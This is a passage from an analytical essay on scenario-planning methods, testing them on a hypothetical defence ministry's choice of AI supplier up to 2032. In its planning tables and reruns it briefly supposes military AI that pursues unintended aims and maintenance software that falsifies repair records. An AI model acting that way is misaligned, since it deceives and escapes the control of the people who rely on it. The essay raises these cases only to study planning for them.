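Both results could be right. Phadnis and colleagues suggest that the difference may arise because the MBA students knew more about their subjects than the undergraduates did about theirs. Someone who knows a subject well may read a story and think of what could go wrong, while someone who knows little may just feel better informed. On AI in 2032, most defence planners are closer to the undergraduates, so the ministry shouldn't assume that its workshop will make people more cautious.

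The third experiment was about framing bias, the tendency to choose differently when the same facts are worded differently. An officer might accept a maintenance system that keeps 90 per cent of vehicles running but reject one that leaves 10 per cent broken. Meissner and Wulf (2013), in *Cognitive benefits of scenario planning*, tested 252 graduate management students and found that scenario planning reduced this bias and improved decision quality more than traditional planning tools did. However, according to Phadnis and colleagues, the students rated their own decisions, and people who have just put effort into a procedure may well think they have decided better.

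*Overcoming strategic persistence* reports an experiment on behaviour, in which players of a business simulation had to abandon a strategy that had stopped working. Analysing multiple scenarios helped them switch, mainly by making them believe in a new strategy, though the size of the effect depended on their earlier performance. The ministry would be in a similar position if its American supplier fell behind in 2030 after four good years.

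It isn't clear whether any of these four experiments used a two-axis matrix. They all compared using scenarios with using none or using other planning tools, so they can't show whether two axes are a good way to choose the scenarios.

### Freight experts and a real matrix

Phadnis and colleagues built four scenarios of the future of American freight transport from crossed axes. They ran tests with them in three one-day workshops, using three or four of the scenarios in each. The participants were executives of transport companies, government planners and other people who knew the region. A transport agency had invited them to help it set priorities for the next 30 years and told them it would use their answers.

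Each expert filled in a questionnaire a few days beforehand, saying whether the agency should make each investment and how confident they were. Phadnis and colleagues then assigned the experts to scenarios at random, while balancing the types of organisation in each group. In the morning, each group discussed one scenario and voted on which investments would be useful or wasteful in it. In the afternoon, everyone met to compare the results across all the scenarios. The experts answered the questionnaire again after each session.

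Experts at a state transport department changed 55 per cent of their 343 judgements by the end of the day, and experts at an ocean port changed 69 per cent of their 285. A change could be as small as one step on the confidence scale. Overall confidence hardly changed. At the port it averaged 81.1 per cent before the workshop and 81.4 per cent after it, which supports neither Schoemaker's result nor Kuhn and Sniezek's. At the state department, however, the number of judgements opposing the investments rose from 69 to 94.

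The changes also tended to match the group's votes. When experts at the port changed their judgement of an investment that their group had voted useful, they became more favourable 63 per cent of the time, compared with 47 per cent for all changed judgements. For investments voted wasteful, they became less favourable 69 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent for all changed judgements. Some of this pattern is to be expected, because the same experts cast the votes. An expert who came to like a rail line that morning would probably have voted for it as well.

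Experts were less likely to change the judgements they had held with the highest confidence. In both workshops they changed about 36 per cent of these, compared with overall rates of 56 and 71 per cent after the morning session. Phadnis and colleagues recognise that this could partly be an artefact, since someone who already supports a project with complete certainty can't become more favourable.

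The result most relevant to the ministry comes from a workshop at a federal transport agency, where 27 experts chose an investment strategy for each of 13 kinds of infrastructure, such as ports and border crossings. The strategies ranged from building specific projects, the least flexible, to setting aside money for that kind of infrastructure and deciding later. The experts chose the least flexible strategy 65 per cent of the time before the workshop and 50 per cent afterwards. They chose the second most flexible strategy 12 per cent of the time before and 23 per cent afterwards. If the ministry's officials reacted similarly, they would be more likely to ask for the right to leave the supplier contract in 2029.

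This is the best evidence that a matrix can affect real planners, but it has several weaknesses. None of the workshops had a control group, because the agencies needed every expert's advice. A day of discussion without scenarios might have changed as many minds. The questionnaire at the federal agency drew attention to how flexible each strategy was, which could have hinted at the answer a thoughtful planner ought to give. The statistical test treated all 351 answers before and after the workshop as independent, although each expert gave 13 of them, so the result is less certain than it looks. Phadnis and colleagues also didn't check how long the changes lasted.

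People who share a matrix can still disagree about what its axes are for. Van 't Klooster and van Asselt (2006), in *Practicing the scenario axes technique*, followed professional futurists at the Netherlands Institute for Spatial Research for two years. They saw three interpretations of the axes in use side by side, as a "backbone", a "building scaffold" or a "foundation", although textbooks often present the axes as a structure that brings different perspectives into line. An official who regards the US–China axis as a scaffold, to be removed once the scenarios are built, will accept a story that no longer fits it, while a colleague who regards it as a foundation will call the same story a mistake. Ramirez and Wilkinson's choice between a grid and frames deals with a similar confusion. The study was observation at a single institute, so it can't show how common the problem is or whether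 it makes plans worse.

### Why vivid stories inflate probabilities

People can think more widely but forecast worse after a scenario exercise. The psychologist Philip Tetlock found signs of this in an experiment described in his 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment*, in which he asked political experts to imagine various ways Canada might break up and various futures for the Japanese economy. Before the exercise, the probabilities they gave to the possible outcomes added up to about 100 per cent, as they should when exactly one outcome will happen. Afterwards, according to Bet On It's *Mind Wide Open*, the average expert's probabilities for Canada added up to 158 per cent.

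Psychologists call this the unpacking effect. "Canada breaks up" is vague and hard for most people to picture. Tetlock's exercise unpacked it into particular stories, such as one in which Quebec leaves, the Maritime provinces try to stay with Ontario, and Alberta considers joining the United States. Each detail makes the story easier to imagine, and people take that ease as a sign that it could happen. While they concentrate on one story, they stop thinking about the others, so they raise their estimate of its probability without lowering their estimates for the rest.

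Tetlock unpacked outcomes into branches and did not cross two axes, but the same thing could happen with a matrix. Suppose a planner at the ministry weighs the reasons for each quadrant against the reasons for everything else:

judged chance = reasons for this quadrant ÷ (reasons for this quadrant + reasons for the other three)

She begins with 40 points' worth of reasons for each of the quadrants where the United States leads and 10 for each of those where China leads. Then she reads the stories one at a time. Each story doubles the weight of its own quadrant while she is reading it, but the other three keep their old weights because she isn't thinking about them. For *Express*, this gives 80 ÷ (80 + 60), or 57.1 per cent. (The weights are invented.)

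| Quadrant | Before the stories | Judged just after its own story | Rescaled to add up to 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Express* | 40% | 57.1% | 37.9% |
| *Branch Line* | 40% | 57.1% | 37.9% |
| *Other Platform* | 10% | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| *Freight* | 10% | 18.2% | 12.1% |
| **Total** | **100%** | **150.6%** | **100%** |

If she could keep all four stories in mind, every weight would double, and *Express* would be back at 80 ÷ 200, or 40 per cent. The stories gave her no evidence for one quadrant over another, and she went wrong because she compared one vivid story with three that had faded.

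Rescaling the numbers corrects the total but doesn't fully remove the distortion. The chance that China leads has still risen from 20 to about 24 per cent, because the less likely quadrants gained proportionally more. LeCompte's *Expert Political Judgment*, a review of Tetlock's book of the same name, describes how experts made similar adjustments when Tetlock confronted them with their inconsistent numbers. Tetlock divided the experts into "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one big theory, and "foxes", who combine many ideas and readily change their minds. The hedgehogs tended to return to the probabilities they had given before the exercise, while the foxes moved towards the relative probabilities they had formed during it.

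Foxes were better forecasters than hedgehogs in most of Tetlock's work, but the exercise inflated their probabilities more. The inflation was also larger for specialists than for non-specialists, for stories about change than for stories in which things stayed the same, and for more detailed stories. Scenario planners want open-minded people, experts and detailed stories about change, and each of these makes the inflation worse.

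This effect could also change a budget. The emergency package for *Other Platform* was worth its cost only if that quadrant had a chance above 5 per cent. If a planner started at 2 per cent and a gripping story tripled the weight she gave the quadrant, her estimate would rise to 6 ÷ (6 + 98), or 5.8 per cent, and she would approve the purchase without having learned anything about China's chances. A story about alignment failure would raise estimates in the same way, so colleagues' greater worry after hearing one doesn't show that they were too calm before. By the same reasoning, a danger with no story may seem less likely than it should next to four that have one.

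The ministry could reduce the problem by asking for probabilities before anyone writes a story, and again afterwards, showing all four summaries on one page. Anyone who raised a probability would have to name the new evidence for the increase.

### Do scenarios make forecasts more accurate?

Probabilities that add up to 158 per cent are wrong whatever happens in Canada, but it is harder to show that the exercise made the experts less accurate. Bet On It says outright that it did, because they gave higher probabilities to events that never happened. LeCompte calls the evidence limited, which seems fairer, because Tetlock studied two countries and could observe only one outcome for each. If Canada had broken up, the experts who raised their probability of a breakup would have scored well.

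A much larger experiment points the other way. Mellers, Tetlock and other researchers ran it while competing in a forecasting tournament sponsored by IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services. In the first year, which began in September 2011, they randomly assigned about 1,600 people to scenario training, probability training or no training (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014, *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*). Each course took about 45 minutes. Participants gave probabilities for events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office by a certain date.

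Mellers and colleagues measured accuracy with the Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between a forecast and what happened, so lower is better. A forecaster who gives an event a 90 per cent chance scores 0.02 if it happens (0.1² + 0.1²) and 1.62 if it doesn't (0.9² + 0.9²). Overall, people with scenario training did better than people with none, and people with probability training did better still. Among people working alone, forecasts made in a question's first week scored an average of 0.44 without training, 0.41 with scenario training and 0.40 with probability training. But for forecasts made in the last week, teams with scenario training scored 0.24, slightly worse than the 0.22 of teams with no training.

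The training probably helped because it taught people to avoid the mistakes Tetlock had seen earlier. It encouraged them to imagine more futures, but also warned them not to overpredict change or let the probabilities of competing outcomes add up to more than one. Collins, in *Better forecasting*, adds that the training had people identify drivers and consider best and worst cases, both common in scenario workshops. But it did not teach the two-axis matrix, and intuitive-logics workshops normally leave out the part about probabilities.

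In the second year, Mellers and colleagues kept probability training and dropped scenario training, so the result for scenarios comes from only one year. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) found that less than an hour of training against common biases improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent over four years of tournaments. A ministry that mainly wants better forecasts could therefore start with a short course in probability, which would cost far less than a set of scenarios. But the questions in the first two years stayed open for an average of 102 days. Nobody knows whether the same training would improve judgements about AI in 2032, which can't be scored for years.

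### Do readers think the quadrants are equally likely?

None of these studies tested whether a matrix's four equal boxes lead people to see the four scenarios as equally likely. Phadnis and colleagues asked for recommendations and confidence, not for the probability of each scenario. Tetlock asked for probabilities, but his experts weren't looking at a matrix. The effect is plausible but still a guess. In other settings, psychologists have found a related habit called partition dependence, in which people who spread probability over a list of options tend towards equal shares.

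The lopsided answers on governance in CFR's survey are weak evidence that experts don't always treat the possible outcomes as equally likely. But the respondents were giving their own opinions on one axis at a time, so the result may not apply to a minister whose briefing presents four finished scenarios, each with a name and its own page.

Researchers could test this directly and cheaply by showing several hundred officials the ministry's four stories, half of them as a matrix and half as a plain list, and asking how likely each story is. If the layout matters, the matrix group's answers should be closer to 25 per cent each than the list group's. Within each group, some people could judge every story separately while others divide 100 points among the four. Separate judgements would show whether the probabilities add up to more than 100 per cent, as they did in Tetlock's exercise. Dividing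 points would hide this and might itself encourage equal shares.

None of the studies above used scenarios about AI, and the same experiment could fill that gap too. The freight experts had spent their careers with roads, ports and railways, and they changed their minds least when they were certain. The national-security figures whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed weren't confident that they could predict AI at all. People like them may change their minds more readily after reading a scenario, so it is more important to find out whether those changes improve their judgement.

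## Methods that keep more than two uncertainties

Officials can't learn from the ministry's four stories what happens if alignment fails or criminals catch up, because neither of these varies between the stories. Other methods let planners vary more uncertainties, but they take more time, modelling or expert judgement than a matrix, and most still leave people to pick a few stories from a long list.

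### Morphological analysis

Ritchey (2022), in *General Morphological Analysis*, points out that a two-dimensional typology is a small morphological model. To build a larger one, planners list the possible outcomes of every uncertainty. They then take each pair of outcomes from different uncertainties and ask only whether both could be true at once. If not, they strike out every combination of outcomes that contains the pair.

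With n two-way uncertainties, there are 2ⁿ configurations and n(n − 1)/2 pairs of uncertainties. Each pair needs four judgements, which makes 2n(n − 1) judgements in total.

| Two-way uncertainties | Configurations | Pairwise judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 16 | 24 |
| 6 | 64 | 60 |
| 9 | 512 | 144 |
| 12 | 4,096 | 264 |

With fewer than six uncertainties, checking pairs takes at least as many judgements as reading every configuration, though each judgement is easier. In larger models, checking pairs takes far fewer judgements. *Principles of Cross-Consistency Assessment in General Morphological Modelling* (Ritchey, 2015) gives an example in which eight uncertainties with four outcomes each produce 65,536 configurations but only 448 pairs to judge.

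Suppose the ministry adds controllability and diffusion to its two axes. Military AI either obeys its users or often pursues unintended aims, though staff can still shut it down. Criminal gangs have tools that are either well behind the best or nearly level with them. All four uncertainties describe conditions at the end of 2032. The planners make their 24 judgements in six groups of four:

| Pair of uncertainties | Judgement |
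|---|---|
| Progress and leader | All four combinations are possible |
| Progress and controllability | All four are possible, since cheap, familiar tools can also disobey |
| Progress and gangs' tools | Strike out "plateaus" with "well behind" |
| Leader and controllability | All four are possible |
| Leader and gangs' tools | All four are possible |
| Controllability and gangs' tools | All four are possible |

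If the best systems stop improving in 2028, gangs two years behind will have equally good tools by 2030. Ruling out combinations in which progress stops but gangs stay two years behind removes four configurations and leaves twelve. It also exposes a mistake in *Branch Line* and *Freight*, where progress slows in 2028 but gangs are still supposed to be two years behind at the end. The planners missed this because they had treated diffusion as background.

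| | AI obeys, gangs well behind | AI obeys, gangs nearly level | AI disobeys, gangs well behind | AI disobeys, gangs nearly level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Express* | The original story | Gangs attack allied networks with tools as good as the ministry's | American software moves fuel between allied bases without approval | Gangs learn to trigger faults in the American software |
| *Other Platform* | The original story | Gangs and Chinese forces both have better tools than the ministry | Chinese systems enter allied networks without orders from Beijing | The ministry can't tell whether Beijing, a gang or a stray system attacked it |
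| *Branch Line* | Struck out | Cheap tools work well for armies and gangs alike | Struck out | Maintenance tools falsify repair records, and gangs find out which vehicles won't start |
| *Freight* | Struck out | China has drones in large numbers, and gangs use similar software | Struck out | Neither side can fully rely on its own drones |

The old matrix allowed only one scenario in each row. The planners can now distinguish a scenario in which well-equipped gangs are attacking a ministry from one in which the ministry's own software is failing, and see that both could happen under American leadership.

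Ritchey sorts reasons for striking out a pair into three types. The first is logical contradiction between the two conditions in a pair. In a Swedish study of bomb shelters, building "only" in the largest cities contradicted giving everyone shelters of the same quality. The second is that a pair is impossible or highly improbable given what people know about the world, as with a policy of preventing earthquakes. The third is normative, meaning that planners consider the pair undesirable or ineffective. Ritchey advises using normative reasons with care and labelling them clearly. The ministry struck out its pair for the second type of reason. Governments could conceivably keep the best models away from gangs for four years, so the planners should write down why they doubt it.

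Planners can also strike out too many pairs. For example, someone may propose removing the pair "China leads" and "gangs well behind", because a plateau in progress gives both China and the gangs time to catch up. But that connection depends on the plateau, which the planners have already dealt with. Striking out this pair would delete two versions of *Other Platform*, including the original, in which progress accelerates and the argument doesn't apply. Ritchey therefore tells planners to ask whether two uncertainties constrain each other directly.

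At five minutes each, the 24 judgements would take two hours. Choosing among the results is harder. Ritchey reports that a typical analysis removes 90 or even 99 per cent of configurations, but the ministry removed only 25 per cent and can't write detailed stories for all twelve that remain.

### How three groups shortened their lists

The Government Office for Science started its original 2023 scenarios from five uncertainties. Combining the two extreme outcomes of each gave 32 configurations. Consistency checks removed 19, leaving 13. Experts then voted for the five they considered most diverse and informative. More than 70 experts contributed to the exercise.

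For the 2026 revision, the office separated labour displacement from adoption, bringing the number of uncertainties to six, and scored every story from 1 to 5 on each. Six five-point scales allow 15,625 configurations (5⁶), and checking every pair of scores from different scales for consistency would take 375 judgements. The office rewrote the stories and added one with new themes, *Augmented Growth*, to give a more balanced picture of risks and opportunities. Balance is a sensible reason to include a story, but it doesn't show that the other configurations are inconsistent.

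The revised set has no story that combines steady progress with unreliable systems. AI systems are generally safe in both stories where progress continues without slowing or taking off, *Augmented Growth* and *Transformation Economy*. Security is poor only in *Open Frontier*, where progress slows, and *Take-Off*, where it accelerates sharply. A department that wants to study the missing case has to combine parts of different stories. The office says that the real future will include elements of each.

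CFG started with 25 parameters that could change major decisions. It kept nine that it judged reasonably independent of one another and neither too early nor too late in the chain of causes. It dropped security against theft of model weights by non-state actors, for example, reasoning that theft mainly affects whether powerful open models exist and who leads. The ministry similarly merged AI agency into AI progress.

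Nine yes-or-no parameters give 512 configurations. CFG explains four rules it used to remove some of them:

- **No automated AI research, no scalable alignment.** CFG considered alignment less critical in these futures.
- **No automated AI research, but an escalating US–China race.** It doubted that governments would make AI a national-security priority without the rapid gains that automated research could bring.
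- **A clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China, without an international agreement.** It assumed that one developer couldn't be a year ahead of everyone if the United States was less than a year ahead of China.
- **Powerful open-weight models without large-scale misuse.** It accepted that this was possible but found misuse more relevant to policy.

The rule about front-runners works if the front-runner is American. But if a Chinese developer were a year ahead of everyone, the leading American developer would be behind China, and therefore less than a year ahead of it. CFG's definitions, taken literally, allow this, so the rule also removes futures like *Other Platform*.

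Together, the four rules leave 210 of the 512 configurations. The two based on consistency or plausibility would leave 336 on their own, and the two based on relevance remove another 126. CFG then sorted the remaining configurations into about ten archetypes. If a change in, say, alignment or open-weight models would not make a real difference to decisions, CFG merged the variation into another story. After expert feedback, it published five core stories with alternative endings.

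For *AI National Security Scenarios*, Cass-Beggs and da Mota's three variables gave only 30 configurations (5 × 2 × 3). Checking pairs would have saved nothing, since there are 31 pairs to judge. They chose the futures they thought officials most needed to consider:

| Decision | Configurations left |
|---|---|
| Start with every combination | 30 |
| Treat a plateau and continued fast development as interchangeable | 24 |
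| Skip AGI, as a brief stage before superintelligence | 18 |
| For less capable AI, consider only controllable systems | 12 |
| Choose the final stories | 5 |

None of these decisions removes an impossible future. Cass-Beggs and da Mota consider every combination potentially worth exploring, and they prefer extreme scenarios because governments tend to neglect them.

### Whether a vote brings the omissions back

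Choosing scenarios by vote or by interest can produce the same omissions as the matrix. CFG and the Canadian workshop both kept a story about losing control of very capable AI, but they removed most futures in which less capable systems disobey. The British set does better because it includes rogue systems among the threats in *Open Frontier*, even though progress has slowed in that scenario.

These omissions do less harm than those of a matrix because the groups published their reasons. A reader who disagrees with CFG about open-weight models can restore the missing configurations and see what changes. The planners in the ministry's original workshop never considered AI progress and alignment failure together, so they left no reasons for a reader to dispute.

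A simple rule would protect the ministry from another lopsided vote: every pair of outcomes that survived the consistency check must appear in at least one story. The planners struck out one of 24 pairs, and five stories are enough to cover the other 23:

| Starting story | Progress | Leader | Military AI | Gangs' tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Express* | Accelerates | United States | Obeys | Well behind |
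| *Express*, with both dangers | Accelerates | United States | Disobeys | Nearly level |
| *Other Platform*, with disobedient AI | Accelerates | China | Disobeys | Well behind |
| *Branch Line*, with disobedient AI | Plateaus | United States | Disobeys | Nearly level |
| *Freight*, corrected | Plateaus | China | Obeys | Nearly level |

Five stories is only one more than the matrix has, and the minister reads about alignment failure at both speeds of progress. The rule doesn't cover every combination of three outcomes. For example, no story combines fast progress, obedient AI and gangs that are nearly level. Participants could still vote between different sets of five stories, but they couldn't vote to drop an uncertainty.

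### Cross-impact balance

Morphological analysis shows which outcomes can coexist, but not which ones make each other more likely. Cross-impact balance uses experts' judgements about influence to find configurations that hold together. Weimer-Jehle (2009), in *Properties of Cross-Impact Balance Analysis*, describes the procedure. Experts score how strongly each outcome promotes or hinders every outcome of the other uncertainties, usually from −3 to +3. Planners take a configuration and add up the scores that its members give to each possible outcome. The configuration is self-consistent if, for every uncertainty, the outcome it contains scores at least as high as the alternatives:

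Σ C(zᵢ → zⱼ) ≥ Σ C(zᵢ → l)

Here zⱼ is the configuration's outcome for uncertainty j, l is any alternative, and each sum adds the influences of all the other outcomes in the configuration.

Weimer-Jehle's example has five people who influence one another's opinions on a public question. Each can agree with a statement about it, disagree or be indifferent, so there are 243 configurations (3⁵), of which only two are self-consistent. In one, everyone is indifferent. In the other, Nancy and Max agree with the statement and Tom, Ray and Helen disagree. Tom and Ray share the same opinion in both configurations, although neither influences the other directly.

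The ministry's planners could use these invented scores:

| If this happens | Score for "US leads" | Score for "AI obeys" | Score for "gangs well behind" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress accelerates | +2 | −2 | +2 |
| Progress plateaus | −1 | +2 | −3 |
| The United States leads | – | 0 | +1 |
| China leads | – | 0 | −1 |
| Gangs are well behind | +1 | 0 | – |
| Gangs are nearly level | −1 | 0 | – |

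The opposite outcome always gets the opposite score, so acceleration gives "AI disobeys" a score of +2. For simplicity, nothing in this example influences the pace of progress, and controllability influences nothing else.

The original *Express* fails the test because "AI obeys" scores −2 and "AI disobeys" scores +2, although its American lead and its lagging gangs each score +3. The planners assumed that developers would keep control of systems they were releasing every few months, but nothing in their scores supports that. They could defend the story by arguing that a country with a secure lead has time to work on safety. If they scored that influence at +2, obedience and disobedience would tie at zero, and *Express* would pass.

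Without that change, two of the sixteen configurations are self-consistent. One is *Express* with disobedient AI and gangs well behind. The other is *Freight* with obedient AI and gangs nearly level. To find them, planners can start with any configuration, switch each failing outcome to the one with the highest score, and repeat until nothing changes or the process enters a loop. They have to try every starting point to be sure of finding every self-consistent configuration.

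A single disputed score can change the result. Suppose a specialist thinks progress will accelerate because training becomes cheaper, which would help China. If the planners therefore change the score for acceleration's effect on an American lead from +2 to −2, *Other Platform* with disobedient AI and lagging gangs replaces *Express* as one of the two answers. The planners should report which scores most affect the result, along with the configurations.

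The method also needs more judgements, because it scores each direction of influence separately. Four uncertainties with two outcomes each need 48 scores, and nine need 288. Requiring opposite outcomes to have opposite scores, as the ministry does, halves the work. *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* (2026) combines the method with simulated experts and tests how shocks to the scores change the results. Simulated panels could save a great deal of workshop time, but a ministry using one would be relying on AI to judge whether AI will obey.

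A configuration that fails the test is unstable if the scores are right, but the world could still pass through it during a six-year contract. If the ministry planned only for the two self-consistent futures, it would be preparing for fewer futures than the matrix contains.

### Scenario discovery

Robust decision making, a method associated with RAND, starts with a draft plan. Analysts build a computer model of how the plan performs, run it under hundreds or thousands of combinations of assumptions, and mark the cases in which the plan fails. In the last step, called scenario discovery, they look for a simple set of conditions that describes most of the failures, and those conditions become the scenario.

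The ministry's race to repair its logistics software before gangs get an AI system that can exploit the flaws can serve as a tiny model. With the single supplier, repairs take nine months, plus any wait for that supplier to match a new Chinese system. The number of months in which gangs can attack is then:

exposure = supplier's delay + 9 − gangs' lag

A negative result means the ministry finishes in time. Suppose the plan fails if exposure exceeds three months. The analysts test every combination of delays from 0 to 7 months and lags from 1 to 24 months, and the plan fails in 68 of the 192 cases.

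They then look for a short description of the failures. "Gangs are no more than eight months behind" covers 64 cases, and 58 of them are failures. That is 91 per cent of the cases it covers and 85 per cent of all 68 failures. The description doesn't include which country leads. The planners had rejected diffusion as an axis, but this analysis would make it the main scenario for testing the contract.

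They can also use the model to improve the plan. If better-trained staff cut the repair time from nine months to four, failures fall from 68 to 28. All the remaining failures occur when the American supplier is at least as many months behind as the gangs are, so the planners might next look for a second supplier.

The 68 failures out of 192 don't mean that the contract has a 35 per cent chance of failing, because the analysts had no reason to consider every case equally likely. More importantly, the analysts can discover only dangers they put into the model. This model leaves out alignment failure, and nobody knows how to write a reliable equation for when an AI system will start pursuing unintended aims. The method works best when people understand how a plan could fail but don't know the values of the inputs. It also needs modellers and usable data, which makes it much more expensive than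 a workshop.

### Looking for more kinds of cause

Planners can also keep the intuitive-logics workshop and examine its stories more closely. Derbyshire and Wright (2017), in *Augmenting the Intuitive Logics scenario planning method*, argue that the standard approach concentrates too much on one of Aristotle's four kinds of cause. This is efficient cause, in which one event brings about the next. Wright and colleagues explain how the other three apply to scenarios, and each suggests a question about *Express*:

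- Material cause is about what something is made of and when it changes character, as water does when it freezes. At what point does the ministry's software change from a tool that waits for approval into an agent that acts first?
- Formal cause covers the laws, plans and social structures that help or hinder action. Does the supplier's contract let the ministry inspect a model, or switch it off without paying a penalty?
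- Final cause is about the motives of powerful people and organisations. Would a supplier that wants its contract renewed report a fault promptly?

These questions could bring AI agency and alignment failure into a story without making either one an axis, and asking them takes little more than a longer workshop. However, they help planners better explain a future already chosen, and they don't guarantee that anyone will choose a different one.

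Derbyshire and Wright also stress that several chains of causes can lead to the same future. In the ministry's version of *Other Platform*, China leads because one of its laboratories needs fewer chips. China could also take the lead because it steals American models, or because an accident persuades Washington to pause development. Analysts who watch only for new training methods would miss both of these routes. Writing two or three routes to each scenario would give them a better list of warning signs.

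### Keeping the matrix and rerunning it

The advantage of two axes is that people can remember four stories and discuss them without looking anything up. A minister can ask how a proposal would fare in *Freight*, and everyone in the room will know what she means. Few people could do the same with twelve configurations. Wright and colleagues note that people can process only a limited number of concepts at once, which they also see as a reason to break complex problems into parts. CFG displayed its results on two axes, even though it had chosen its method to get beyond two.

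A matrix is also much faster to produce. CFG took eight months to go from its first scenarios to the final versions, while a group using the British worksheet goes from choosing axes to naming futures in an afternoon. A ministry that can't spare eight months is better off with a matrix than with an unfinished morphological analysis.

The quickest fix is to keep the four stories and rerun each one twice, first with alignment failure and then with wide diffusion. In the first rerun, the planners assume that military AI starts pursuing unintended aims in 2030, though staff can still shut it down. In the second, they assume that AI is obedient again and that gangs have tools nearly as good as the best. Each time, they ask what happens to the ministry's forces and which budget would leave them more effective. At fifteen minutes each, the eight reruns take two hours. Cass-Beggs and da Mota suggest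 something similar when they list further variables, such as the balance between cyber offence and defence, and invite readers to vary the scenarios with them.

The ministry's results might look like this:

| | Original story | Alignment fails | Gangs are nearly level |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Express* | Single supplier | Split budget | Split budget |
| *Branch Line* | Single supplier | Split budget | Single supplier |
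| *Freight* | Split budget | Split budget | Split budget |
| *Other Platform* | Split budget | Split budget | Split budget |

Under alignment failure, the split budget wins in every scenario because fewer units depend on the same faulty model. In *Express*, it also wins when gangs are nearly level, because its better-trained staff can repair software faster. In *Branch Line*, new systems have stopped exposing new flaws, so the ministry can repair its software once and keep using the cheaper American tools.

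American leadership alone no longer makes the single supplier the better choice. The supplier's systems must also obey instructions and, if progress is fast, gangs must stay well behind. A minister who still prefers that supplier could require yearly independent reliability tests and a right to leave the contract if the systems fail them.

The reruns change one condition at a time, so they miss cases in which gangs exploit a fault in disobedient AI. They also assume the rest of the story stays the same, although a serious alignment failure could slow progress or end the United States' lead. If a rerun changes the plot that much, the planners should write it up as a fifth story and drop its quadrant label.
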